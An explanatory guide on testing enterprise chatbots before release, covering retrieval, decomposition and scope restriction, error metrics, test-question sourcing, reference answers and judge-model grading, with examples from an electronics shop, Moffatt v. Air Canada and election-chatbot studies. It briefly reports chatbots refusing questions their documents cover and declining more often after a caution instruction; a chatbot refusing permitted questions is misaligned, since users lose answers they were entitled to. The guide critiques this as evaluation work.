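# Testing chatbots before release: how to find out whether retrieval, decomposition and scope restriction reduce errors

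## What an enterprise chatbot is and what a test before release has to show

An enterprise chatbot is one that an organisation offers to customers, citizens or staff for a defined purpose, such as answering passengers' questions about air fares or employees' questions about leave. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. An LLM can write a fluent answer to almost any question, whether or not the answer is true. Organisations therefore add mitigations, which are parts or settings intended to reduce wrong answers.

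Testing before release has to show how often the finished chatbot gives wrong answers to the questions its users will actually ask, and whether a given mitigation reduced that error rate. The second is harder to establish because a chatbot can improve for reasons unrelated to the mitigation.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a detailed set of voluntary guidelines. It draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications, and on comments from more than 60 companies. It covers five risks, including biased decisions and leaks of private data. The relevant one here is what IMDA calls hallucination and inaccuracy, meaning output that is wrong about the world or about a specific source, such as a company's policy. The guidelines are mainly for testing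 an application after developers have built it and put its safeguards in place, but before the public can use it. Each organisation sets its own pass mark.

### The path of one question

Suppose an electronics shop runs a chatbot, and a customer types: "I bought wireless headphones ten days ago. Can I get a refund?"

An input filter first screens the message for abuse and sensitive content. If the customer had pasted in a credit card number, the filter could have removed it. A router, which is a small program or a second model, then sorts messages by subject. It sends refund questions to one set of documents and delivery questions to another, and it may pass complaints to a human. A routing mistake is easy to overlook because the later steps still work normally, but on the wrong material.

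The document search looks for passages that match the customer's question in the shop's knowledge base, its collection of policies and help pages. Some searches match keywords. Others compare meanings, which they represent as lists of numbers, so that "money back" can find a page headed "Refunds". The chatbot then joins the passages to the question and to the system prompt, standing instructions that the customer normally doesn't see ("answer only from the passages supplied; be brief; decline questions that are not about the shop"). The language model receives all of this as one text and writes an answer. Finally, an output filter checks the answer for harmful or misleading statements and for personal data, and either lets it through or blocks it.

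Real products vary in their components. IMDA lists the two filters, the system prompt, the knowledge base and the model as typical, and a small chatbot may not need a router. In every case, the customer sees only the final response, whichever component an error came from.

### How an answer can fail

The shop's rules in this example come mostly from a sample answer in IMDA's guide. The shop refunds wireless headphones in full if the customer returns them within 14 days. The customer pays the return postage, and the shop processes the refund within five to seven business days of receipt. One invented exception is that the shop does not take back in-ear headphones once the customer has opened the box.

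The chatbot might give the customer a plain falsehood, such as a limit of 60 days when the limit has never been 60 days. In a well-known real case, Llama 2, an early model from Meta, gave testers the false answer that Californians could vote by text message. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* pointed out that no US state allows this.

The chatbot might also add that any branch will exchange the headphones, when no document mentions exchanges. That claim is unsupported. Even if it happens to be true, the chatbot was right by luck, and nobody at the shop can trace the claim to a source.

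An outdated document can cause an error that checking the answer against the retrieved page won't catch. If the knowledge base still contains last year's refund page, with a 30-day limit that no longer applies, the model can repeat the limit accurately and still mislead the customer.

The chatbot might also reply, "Yes, you can return them within 14 days." That is correct but omits the exception for opened in-ear headphones, so a customer who has opened a pair will post them back at their own expense and get no refund. Finally, the chatbot might decline to answer a question that its documents cover. Such a needless refusal doesn't misinform anyone, but it defeats the purpose of having a chatbot.

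Questions about voting resemble questions about company policy in that the rules have deadlines and exceptions and sometimes change, and researchers have tested general-purpose chatbots on them at scale. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) examined six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research group, and counted inaccurate, outdated and incomplete answers separately. They labelled an answer "incomplete" if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still run into problems, for example by missing a required step and having a ballot rejected. Of the English answers to ordinary voter questions, 6 percent were inaccurate, 6 percent outdated and 16 percent incomplete or unclear. The share of bad answers was therefore 12 percent without the last group or 29 percent with it (the parts are rounded). An organisation has to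 decide whether an answer that leaves out an exception counts as an error before it looks at its own results.

A chatbot can also fail to answer more often in one language than in another. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test of seven AI services conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. When testers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32 percent of the attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

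### What one wrong answer cost

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same message linked to a page where the airline ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid the full fare, applied for the reduced fare within days, and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline. In February an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

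British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal answered that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. It found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

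The sum is small, and the case is weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and according to the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, the decision leaves unclear whether it used AI at all. The tribunal also didn't explain what reasonable care would have involved. But asking the chatbot a test question about applying after the flight, and checking its answer against the airline's own bereavement page, would very probably have exposed the contradiction.

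### Putting numbers on answers

Graders often start from a reference answer, which the organisation has agreed beforehand is correct. The reference answer for the headphones contains six claims: a refund is possible, the limit is 14 days, the customer pays postage, the refund is in full, the refund takes five to seven business days, and opened in-ear headphones are excluded.

Suppose the chatbot's answer makes four claims, three of them true. It gets the refund, the 14 days and the postage right, but wrongly promises the money within two days because the search found an old page with that figure. Completeness is the share of the required points that the answer contains, here three of six, or 50 percent. Groundedness is how far the documents given to the chatbot support its claims, whether or not those documents are right. If the old page supports all four claims, groundedness is 100 percent,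 even though one claim is false and half the required information is missing.

Answers can also become more accurate over time and still be incomplete. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI before the 2026 US midterms, found that accuracy had improved but answers to common voter questions were still incomplete and inconsistent.

The remaining measures describe a whole batch of questions. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct when checked against the facts or the reference answer. The answer rate is the share of questions that the chatbot answers instead of declining. Wrong answers divided by all questions asked give the error rate per question; divided by only the questions the chatbot answered, they give the error rate per answer. Here are invented results for the shop's chatbot before and after an instruction to decline whenever it is unsure:

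| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 100 | 100 |
| Questions answered | 80 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 68 | 42 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 |
| Answer rate | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 84% |
| Error rate per question | 12% | 8% |
| Error rate per answer | 15% | 16% |

The shop's chatbot now gives a third fewer wrong answers. But the answers it does give are slightly less likely to be correct than before, and 26 customers who used to get a correct answer now get none. Either error rate on its own would be misleading.

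### Three mitigations, three hypotheses

Retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means searching a set of documents and giving the model the passages found, so that it can answer from them. The idea is that a model given the current refund page doesn't need to guess, and that the shop can change the chatbot's answers by changing the page.

Decomposition splits a question or task into smaller steps that the system handles or checks separately. For the headphones, one step could identify the product, another find the general rule, another look for exceptions, and a last one compare each sentence of the draft with the documents. A separate step for exceptions may catch one that a single pass misses. But if the first step mistakes the in-ear headphones for another kind, the later steps will build on that error and produce a wrong answer.

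Scope restriction limits the chatbot to a defined set of topics and makes it decline the rest. IMDA gives the example of a retail chatbot that explains the refund policy for a television but will not discuss whether parents should be held responsible for their children's crimes. That boundary is easy to draw, but requests that sound related to the business are harder to classify. For example, a flight-booking assistant should decline to cancel a stranger's ticket but should not turn away passengers who want to cancel their own.

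Retrieval, decomposition and scope restriction are all reasonable ways to try to reduce errors, but adding one of them doesn't show that it worked. With retrieval, for example, the search may return the wrong page or an old one. Even when it returns the right page, the model may not use it, or may have been able to answer correctly without it. If errors do fall, the reason may be that the developers switched to a newer model in the same week, or that the chatbot is declining to answer more often.

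High error rates do not prove that a mitigation failed, either. De la Fuente and colleagues ran their tests with web search enabled, which is a form of retrieval, and 29 percent of the English answers still had one of the faults above. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, based 20 percent of its English answers on past election cycles. But the researchers wanted to measure what a typical voter would see, so they did not run the same questions with search turned off. The answers might have been far worse without it. Testers need to run the same questions with and without a part to find out what it contributes.

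### Testing the whole and testing the parts

IMDA uses the term "output testing" for testing the complete application. Testers treat the chatbot as a black box, sending in questions and grading the answers without examining the steps in between. Because every filter and instruction is in place, the results reflect what users will encounter. They can also show which topics the chatbot handles badly, for instance that it answers financial questions well but medical ones poorly, but they seldom reveal the cause.

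Component testing examines the parts inside a chatbot. Testers can test one part alone, for example by giving the document search a hundred questions and counting how often it returns the right passage. Or they can run the whole chatbot with and without that part. Researchers call this second procedure an ablation, and it is the one that directly tests whether a mitigation works.

Component tests are worth running even when the answers look good. IMDA points out that an application can give a correct answer even if its search returned irrelevant documents. For example, the shop's chatbot might know the 14-day limit from its training. It would then pass an output test but fail once the shop changed the limit to 21 days, because its broken search would not retrieve the new page.

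### The finished product and the bare model

Companies that develop language models usually offer them both as a consumer product, on a website or in an app, and through a developer interface (API), which lets other programs send text to the model directly. Testers like the developer interface because a script can send it thousands of questions, but the answers may differ from those the public gets. De la Fuente and colleagues used developer interfaces for five of their six models, and they warn that these do not necessarily include the system prompts, content filters and election safeguards of the consumer versions.

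The difference matters for any test that compares products by name, such as the one for Innovating for the Public Good. Gardner reports that 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics in the test's October sample were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Gardner does not specify whether the testers used the consumer products or developer interfaces.

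The choice affects what the figures mean, because a test without the safeguards cannot measure a product that has them. If the testers used developer interfaces, missing safeguards could account for some of Claude's errors. If they used the consumer products, voters would have met the same errors. De la Fuente and colleagues also found Claude well behind the best model, with 64 percent of English answers accurate and complete against 89 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but they tested both models through developer interfaces. Testers could settle the matter by putting the same questions through both channels in the same week, with graders who do not know which channel produced each answer.

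The week matters because products change. In mid-October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would connect Claude to a database of official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). A sample taken in October could come from before or after such a change.

An organisation building its own chatbot typically pays to use a model through a developer interface and adds its own prompt, documents and filters, so the model's published scores describe a system its customers will never use. These additions may make the answers better or worse, and IMDA advises developers to check that an application is at least as safe as its underlying model. The shop therefore has to put its refund questions to the version it intends to release, with the same documents and settings,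 and preferably through the chat window its customers will use.

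## Choosing the test questions and the reference answers

A test measures a chatbot's accuracy only on the questions in it. If the electronics shop tests its chatbot on 100 questions customers rarely ask, the shop learns little about the answers customers will usually get. An organisation can collect questions people have asked, have its own experts write them, borrow a public benchmark (a ready-made set of questions and answers), or have a language model generate them from its documents. Each source leaves something out, so most organisations need more than one.

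### Questions from users, experts and public benchmarks

Real questions are the best guide to what users want and how they word it. A chatbot has no logs before its release, but the organisation usually has customer emails, call notes and searches typed into its website. It can also run a small pilot or a survey, which is cheaper. *EvidenT* (2026), a paper on assistants for company staff, describes a month-long pilot in which 55 employees asked about 4,000 questions. For a survey in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) asked students at Warsaw University of Technology what they had recently needed to know about their studies. The 89 students who replied supplied 322 different questions for a faculty chatbot that was not yet in use.

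Real messages include greetings, half-finished requests and images, as in the customer-service logs from the car and consumer-electronics industries that Yoon and Park (2026) used in *Staged Linguistic Seeding*. They roughly labelled 6,000 queries and classed 59 percent as needing something other than an answer, such as a question back to the customer or a transfer to a person. If testers discard such messages as unsuitable, the test will be easier than the work the chatbot will have to do.

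Logs also contain personal data. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark built from Chinese companies' logs, removed sensitive fields automatically and had experts review the result, but still could not publish the raw data. Logs contain little information about new products, or about questions that customers seldom ask but where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

Subject experts can fill those gaps because they know which exceptions people often miss and which rules have just changed. But their questions tend to ask too directly about those details. De la Fuente and colleagues found an example in Utah, where the mail ballot has a field for four identification digits, but a ballot without them can still count if the signature matches. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Three broader questions about voting by mail produced 36 answers,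 of which nine mentioned the digits and only four of those explained the signature check. Similarly, the shop's chatbot may answer "Can I return opened in-ear headphones?" correctly every time but never mention the exception to customers who just ask about returning headphones, so the test should include both questions.

Public benchmarks are useful for comparing products from different suppliers. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), for example, has 500 questions about an invented company with 500,000 documents. But a public benchmark can't test whether a chatbot gives the shop's own refund period correctly. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* also leaves to future work any questions that ask for the latest document on a subject, which is what a customer needs after a policy change. Because the questions are public, a model may also have been trained on them. IMDA encourages organisations whose chatbots rely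 on their own documents to write their own test sets.

### Why generated questions are often too easy

Generating test questions with a language model costs almost nothing. In a typical case, Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, had a model write 300 questions with answers from 50 Vietnamese news articles. They then tested a chatbot that searched the same 50 articles, and human annotators marked 239 of its answers correct. But the model wrote each question from an article that contained the answer. Real users write their questions without seeing the articles, which may not contain the answers.

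Filtering can make such a set even easier. *FormBench* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) is a search benchmark of 55,352 questions from patents on chemical mixtures. One model wrote each question from a passage, and a second model had to pick that passage out of three. The researchers dropped the question if the second model failed, which removes the vague questions that real people ask. On the remaining questions, plain keyword search beat every search model that they had not specially trained for the task. They did not find this surprising, because questions written from a passage tend to share its words.

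Retrieval scores can depend heavily on whether the questions share vocabulary with the documents. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) reworded 506 questions to avoid the vocabulary of the titles in a knowledge base. The score for what keyword search supplied to the model fell from 0.964 to 0.328, and searching by meaning raised it only to 0.596. This was a deliberate stress test, and most customers use at least some of the documents' words, so the usual loss is probably smaller.

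Kucia and Gawlik compared their students' questions directly with 1,851 that Google's Gemini Notebook had generated from the faculty's web pages and documents:

| | Generated | From students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Questions that no single page answers | 0% | 49% |
| Share about the three most-needed pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Search put the right page in its top five | 82–90% | 53–55% |

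The last two rows count only the 165 student questions that had a page. The students wrote questions like "Timetable?", and many of the questions without a page needed live data or personal details. Even the scores of 53 to 55 percent make the search look better than it was, because a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most popular pages would have scored 54.5 percent, as much as the best of the three search set-ups.

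Relying on the generated questions would also have led the faculty to choose a slower search method that was no more accurate on students' questions. A search combining keywords with meaning scored highest on the generated questions, at 89.6 percent against 84.9 percent for meaning alone in the same software. On the students' questions it scored 52.7 percent against 54.5, a difference of three questions, and it took 2.7 seconds per question instead of 1.6. Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that the gap between the two sets may be somewhat exaggerated, because people filling in a survey may write more tersely than people who want an answer.

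Generated questions can also make a system look worse than it is. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) studied the Danish National Encyclopedia, whose users mostly type a bare topic such as "human anatomy". The encyclopedia's combined search found at least one source for 72.2 percent of real queries. A slower method, in which a language model drafts an imaginary answer and the system searches for text resembling it, found sources for 86.4 percent, a gain of 14.2 points. The combined search did badly on generated keyword phrases, so the gain there was 32.9 points. Testing with those phrases would therefore have more than doubled the apparent benefit of the slower method.

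Generated test questions can rank systems much as real questions do, even when the scores differ. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx used real questions put to two internal chatbots at the software company Pega, along with two public datasets. The chatbots consistently did worse on the human questions than on generated ones. Both kinds of question ranked four search settings in much the same order, but they often disagreed about which language model was best, and sometimes ranked the models in opposite orders. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues found that search systems built on GPT-4 had an advantage on queries GPT-4 had written, which may partly explain the disagreement, though the study had only 18 such queries.

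Generated questions are therefore good for checking that the search can reach every document and for choosing simple settings, such as how many passages to retrieve. Van Elburg and colleagues mostly varied settings of this kind. Generated questions are a poor basis for choosing between language models or estimating accuracy, and having a model reword them to sound human doesn't fix this. In *ExpertGenQA* (2025), an automatic quality scorer rated generated questions above expert-written ones after such rewording, although the content of the generated questions had not changed.

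### Sampling by topic and weighting by traffic

Suppose 80 percent of the shop's questions are about delivery and the chatbot gets 4 percent of them wrong. The other 20 percent are about refunds, and it gets 25 percent of those wrong. The error rate that customers experience is each topic's rate multiplied by its share of traffic, added up:

0.80 × 4% + 0.20 × 25% = 3.2% + 5% = 8.2%

A test with equal numbers of delivery and refund questions would give 14.5 percent, the plain average of the two rates. The test contains too many refund questions, even though nothing is wrong with the answers or the grading.

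Copying the traffic exactly would give the right average, but only 20 of 100 questions would be about refunds, too few to show what goes wrong with them. It is better to ask 50 of each kind, report the two error rates separately, and then weight them by their shares of traffic to get the overall rate. Testers can estimate the shares from last year's emails and calls, and should correct them once the chatbot has real traffic. They should also report separately any question whose wrong answer could cost a customer hundreds of dollars, however rare it is.

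In Warsaw, class schedules made up 27 percent of the students' questions but 8.3 percent of the generated ones, while thesis procedures made up 1.2 percent of the students' questions and 6.3 percent of the generated ones. Weighting the topics can correct this imbalance, but it doesn't help if the generated questions are easier than the students' questions on the same topic. The search did worse on the students' questions in six of the seven largest topics that both sets shared.

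De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. They warn that their error rates describe these riskier states and are not national estimates.

### Vague, misspelt and misleading questions

A realistic test set includes questions like "refund??" and "can i retrun hedphones" as well as complete, correctly spelled sentences. IMDA recommends including spelling errors and varied phrasing to make tests realistic. If testers also run a correctly spelled copy of each misspelled question, they can see whether the misspelling caused a failure. According to IMDA, when the testing firm Resaro tested FinMate, a tool that summarises alerts about possible money laundering, 100 of its 400 samples contained deliberate faults such as missing values.

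Some questions can't be answered without more information from the customer. For example, the answer to "Can I return these?" depends on what the customer bought, when, and whether they have opened the box. The reference answer should then allow the chatbot either to ask for the missing facts or to set out the rule for each case. A single-message test can check whether the chatbot asks, but not how it uses the reply. The test set should also include off-topic questions, with a polite refusal as the reference answer.

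Other questions contain a false premise, such as "Since you give refunds for 60 days, where do I send my headphones?" A chatbot that simply supplies the address has confirmed the wrong limit. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote five such leading questions for each state, mostly about familiar claims of election fraud. The models rejected the claim in 91 percent of English answers and endorsed it in 1 percent. They did less well on vaguer concerns, and five of the six failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. The researchers suspect that the models rely on published fact-checks of well-known claims. Nobody publishes fact-checks of rumours about a shop's refund period, so the shop can't assume that its chatbot would do as well.

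### Questions in other languages

The same study is good evidence that a result in one language does not carry over to another. In June 2026 the researchers asked six models 20 questions for each of the ten states, in English and in Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. On the ordinary voter questions, 71 percent of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent of the Spanish ones. All six models did worse in Spanish. The questions were the same in both languages, so a different mix of topics cannot explain the gap.

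Incomplete or unclear answers accounted for about 64 percent of the drop, but the share of outdated and inaccurate answers also rose from 12 to 18 percent. When asked simply whether people can vote by mail in a given state, the models gave a complete and accurate answer 77 percent of the time in English and 42 percent in Spanish. Some answers translated electoral terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices.

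The gap nearly vanished on the leading questions, where the models rejected the false claim in 89 percent of Spanish answers. A Spanish test with only leading questions would therefore have missed the problem. The shop should test the chatbot with ordinary questions in every language it offers and report the results for each language separately. Translated questions make the results comparable, but native speakers should add some of their own, since they may ask about different things or use words a translator wouldn't choose.

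### How many questions to ask

IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more edge cases where the risk is higher. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions to use alongside the generated ones.

Sets of this size expose common faults well. If a chatbot gets a quarter of refund questions wrong, 50 questions will almost certainly reveal it, and the dozen or so wrong answers will often point to a cause, such as an old page. These sets are much weaker evidence that errors are rare. A chatbot that gets 4 percent of refund questions wrong has a 13 percent chance of answering 50 of them without a mistake. A set of 200 has an 82 percent chance of missing an error that affects one question in a thousand. In a set of 50, each question moves the result by two percentage points, so a small improvement after adding a mitigation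 may be luck. Results therefore need a confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true rate).

Adding reworded copies of a question does little to broaden a test set. Fifty versions of the headphones question thoroughly test how a chatbot handles different wording, but they cover only one rule.

### Writing the reference answers

The person responsible for a policy should usually write its reference answer. The answer should list the claims that a full reply must contain, the important exceptions, the source page and the date. De la Fuente and colleagues compiled their reference answers before grading any responses, so that a fluent but wrong chatbot answer could not influence the standard. They checked the answers against official websites and included deadlines, exceptions and pending changes to the law.

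Van Elburg and colleagues created the reference answers for the Pega chatbots by having an expert correct the answers the chatbot had already given. This saves time, but an editor can easily overlook what a draft leaves out, and the resulting reference may favour the chatbot that wrote the draft.

A more serious weakness is that a generated reference answer can contain the same error as the chatbot's answer. If the model that writes the test uses last year's refund page, it will record the old 30-day limit as correct. When the chatbot finds the same page, the test will count its error as a success. Human graders may not catch this. Dang and colleagues had three annotators label every response, but the annotators compared it with the generated answer, not the article. IMDA adds that when documents overlap, a second page may also answer the question, so a search that returns that page is not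 wrong.

Experts will sometimes disagree about the right answer. Dang and colleagues settled disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which works well when one person has misread something but badly when the rule itself is unclear. If two of the shop's managers count the 14 days from purchase and a third counts them from delivery, a vote produces a reference answer but leaves customers with a confusing policy. Whoever is responsible for the policy should decide which date counts and then correct the web page. To find such cases, a second expert can answer a sample of the questions without seeing the first expert's answers.

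Reference answers also go out of date. Arizona used to give voters five business days after a federal election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, but for the 2026 elections the limit was five calendar days. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. A grader using an answer key written under the old law would have marked those answers correct and Gemini's wrong. The shop can guard against this by linking every reference answer to its source page and having someone review the answer whenever the page changes.

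### Keeping some questions back

Developers improve a chatbot by running a set of questions, seeing which answers fail, rewriting a help page or an instruction, and running the questions again. After a few rounds the score will be high, partly because the chatbot has improved and partly because the developers have fixed the answers to those particular questions. Trying ten versions and keeping the one with the best score also inflates the result, since some of that version's lead will be luck. Developers therefore can't use the same questions to certify the chatbot.

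Yoon and Park's system matches each customer's question to a list of stored questions with approved answers. Testing it with questions already on the list raised the success rate of keyword search as much as eightfold, so they kept 30 percent of the phrasings off the list and tested with those. They acknowledge that this split still favored the system, because the same recipes had produced the phrasings both on and off the list. They therefore could not tell from the test how the system would handle questions from independent customers.

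The remedy is to set aside a held-out set of questions before development begins and not use it for tuning. The held-out questions need to differ from the development questions in more than wording. If "Can I send back headphones?" is in the development set and "Do you take headphone returns?" is in the held-out set, fixing the first will probably fix the second. Venugopal and colleagues kept all questions from each patent in the same set, and the shop could do the same with questions about the same rule. Each set still needs some rules from every topic.

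Once developers have read the chatbot's failures on a held-out set and changed the chatbot in response, those questions belong with the development questions. The next release needs new held-out questions, preferably from recent customer messages.

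## Grading the answers

The shop then has to compare each of the chatbot's answers with its reference answer. An answer can be right on most points and wrong on one, so careful graders check each claim separately. This takes people a long time, so testers often give some or all of the work to a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Judge models also make mistakes, which can change the measured error rate by more than a mitigation does.

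### Precision and completeness

IMDA splits its sample refund answer into five claims, and the shop's reference answer adds a sixth, the exception for opened in-ear headphones.

Suppose the chatbot writes: "Yes, we refund wireless headphones if you send them back within 30 days. You pay the postage. The full amount will reach you five to seven business days after we receive them." It makes five claims, which a grader compares with the six in the reference:

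| Reference answer | Chatbot's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A refund is possible | Same | Correct |
| The limit is 14 days | 30 days | False |
| The customer pays the postage | Same | Correct |
| The refund is in full | Same | Correct |
| It takes five to seven business days | Same | Correct |
| Opened in-ear headphones are excluded | Nothing | Missing |

Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are correct:

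precision = correct claims in the answer / all claims in the answer = 4/5 = 80%

Completeness uses the same numerator but divides by the number of claims in the reference:

completeness = correct claims in the answer / all claims in the reference = 4/6 = 67%

The wrong deadline lowers both precision and completeness, because the answer contains a false claim and lacks the true one. The missing exception lowers only completeness. A chatbot can therefore raise its precision by saying less. For example, the reply "Yes, you can get a refund" has a precision of 100 percent and a completeness of 17 percent. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) points out this weakness in scores that measure precision alone.

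IMDA suggests that precision may come first for a question-answering chatbot, since users can ask again if an answer is incomplete. That works for a missing detail the customer knows to ask about, such as who pays the postage, but not for the in-ear exception, because a customer who has never heard of it has no reason to ask.

The completeness formula should count only correct claims that match one in the reference. If the chatbot adds, truthfully, that the shop sells headphone cases, a grader who counts every correct claim will get 5/6, or 83 percent, although the answer contains no more of what the customer needed.

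### From claims to a verdict

To calculate an error rate, the shop still has to decide whether the whole answer passes. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, describes two ways to combine the verdicts. Under a majority rule, an answer with four correct claims and the wrong deadline passes. Under a stricter rule, one refuted claim fails the whole answer. The strict rule suits the shop better, because a customer who trusts the 30-day limit and posts the headphones on day 20 gets no refund, even if the rest of the answer was accurate. Omissions also need a rule, and the simplest is to mark the essential claims in each reference answer.

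Some graders give partial credit instead. In *Trust Before Fusion* (2026), a supported claim earns 1 point, a partly supported claim 0.5, and an unsupported or uncertain claim 0. The paper also explains that a single mark for the whole answer is less sensitive, because an answer can earn credit for being broadly on topic and a wrong year or place in a long text can go unnoticed.

Checking claims separately makes automatic fact-checking more accurate in some cases but not all. In *CREDENCE*, splitting compound statements raised the accuracy of the verdicts on all five benchmarks, but the gain ranged from 0.2 percentage points on statements that were already simple to 25.8 points on complex scientific ones. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found a condition for such gains. Splitting helped when each small claim came with its own matching evidence and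 the verdicts on the small claims were reliable; otherwise it could make no difference or do harm. A grader checking the postage claim should therefore have the passage about postage, not just the whole refund policy. (Developers can also use splitting to improve a chatbot's answers, which is a separate matter from grading them.)

### Why counting shared words fails

Older automatic scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words or short word sequences that an answer shares with the reference. They are cheap and always give the same result, but they can't tell a paraphrase from an error. IMDA's example is that "sofa" does not match "couch". With the refund deadline, the result is worse than unhelpful:

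| Sentence | Words shared with "You must return the headphones within 14 days" | True? |
|---|---|---|
| You must return the headphones within 40 days | 7 of 8 | No |
| Customers have two weeks to send them back | 0 of 8 | Yes |

Newer scoring methods compare meanings and can recognise a paraphrase, but they may still rate two sentences as very similar when the only difference is a number.

Word matching works when the exact wording matters. If the chatbot should decline off-topic questions with one fixed sentence, a simple program can check for that sentence. The developers of GPT-Legal, a Singaporean tool that summarises court judgments, used ROUGE to check whether summaries contained the right legal terms. They checked the facts separately, sentence by sentence, and then had people look for subtler errors.

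### True claims and supported claims

Sometimes there is no reference answer. IMDA gives the example of a chatbot for employees whose source, the company's personnel policy, may change regularly. Testers can then measure groundedness instead, by saving the passages that the search returned for each question and checking every claim in the answer against them. This check can pass a false claim and fail a true one, as the shop's examples show:

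| | The passages support it | The passages don't support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "14 days", from the current refund page | "Any branch will exchange them", which is the shop's practice but is not on any page |
| False | "30 days", from last year's refund page | "60 days", which was never the rule |

The results are most useful if testers also check the answers for accuracy. If a claim is false but the passages support it, the shop should correct or remove a document. If the passages don't support the false claim, either the model invented something or the search missed the right page.

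### How the split changes the score

Precision depends on how finely the grader divides the answer. If the grader treats "the full amount will reach you five to seven business days after we receive them" as one claim instead of two, the same refund answer has four claims, three of them correct, and its precision drops from 80 to 75 percent.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured this effect on biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. They used six methods to split the same texts into claims and calculated the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. This share varied with the method. The average number of claims per biography that followed from the original sentence also varied, from 20.0 with the coarsest method to 42.3 with the finest.

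One method based on grammatical analysis also produced claims that weren't in the original text. From a mention of civil rights it derived "Rights are civil". An encyclopedia is unlikely to confirm that claim, so the biography lost marks because of a grading error. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. With their most fine-grained method, this removed an average of only 1.2 of 43.5 claims per biography. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which splitting a false statement can produce claims that are true but no longer mean the same thing.

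Language models can now split text into claims quite faithfully. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original answer, and three were missing. But the score also depends on how much detail each claim contains. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences, which say that France is in Europe and that its population in 2026 is 64.5 million without the overseas departments. The program VeriScore extracts two claims from these sentences, while RefChecker extracts four. If only the year were wrong, the text would score 50 percent with VeriScore and 75 percent with RefChecker.

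Liu and colleagues' method keeps the population figure as a core fact, attaches the year and the exclusion to it, and marks each part separately. They compared all three methods with human grades for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The methods' scores correlated strongly with the human scores (0.86 to 0.91), and the new method was usually closest, but each method's score for a biography still differed from the human score by 8 to 10 percentage points on average. Averaging over hundreds of answers will cancel out some of these errors, but not a consistent tendency to mark too high or too low.

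The shop should therefore split answers the same way, with the same model and instructions, for every version of the chatbot it wants to compare. Wanner and colleagues found that the worked examples in the instructions affected the split more than the wording did, so it is worth including a few of the shop's own answers, split by hand, as examples. Completeness is less sensitive to how answers are split, because its denominator is a list that the shop's experts wrote beforehand.

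### What a judge model does

A judge model typically receives the question, the reference answer, the chatbot's answer and instructions that define each grade. IMDA warns that such judges can give the same answer different grades on different runs, can assess something other than what the tester meant to measure, and may give longer answers higher grades. It recommends that human experts grade a smaller sample to check that the judge is working as intended.

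The instructions make a large difference, as Dang and colleagues found when they graded the 300 answers from their Vietnamese news chatbot. Their judges had to label each answer TRUE, FALSE or NOT GIVEN. The last label was for refusals, which point to a different fault from false statements: a developer may need to add a document instead of correcting the model. They tried three kinds of instruction:

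- A single prompt defined the labels and asked for one of them.
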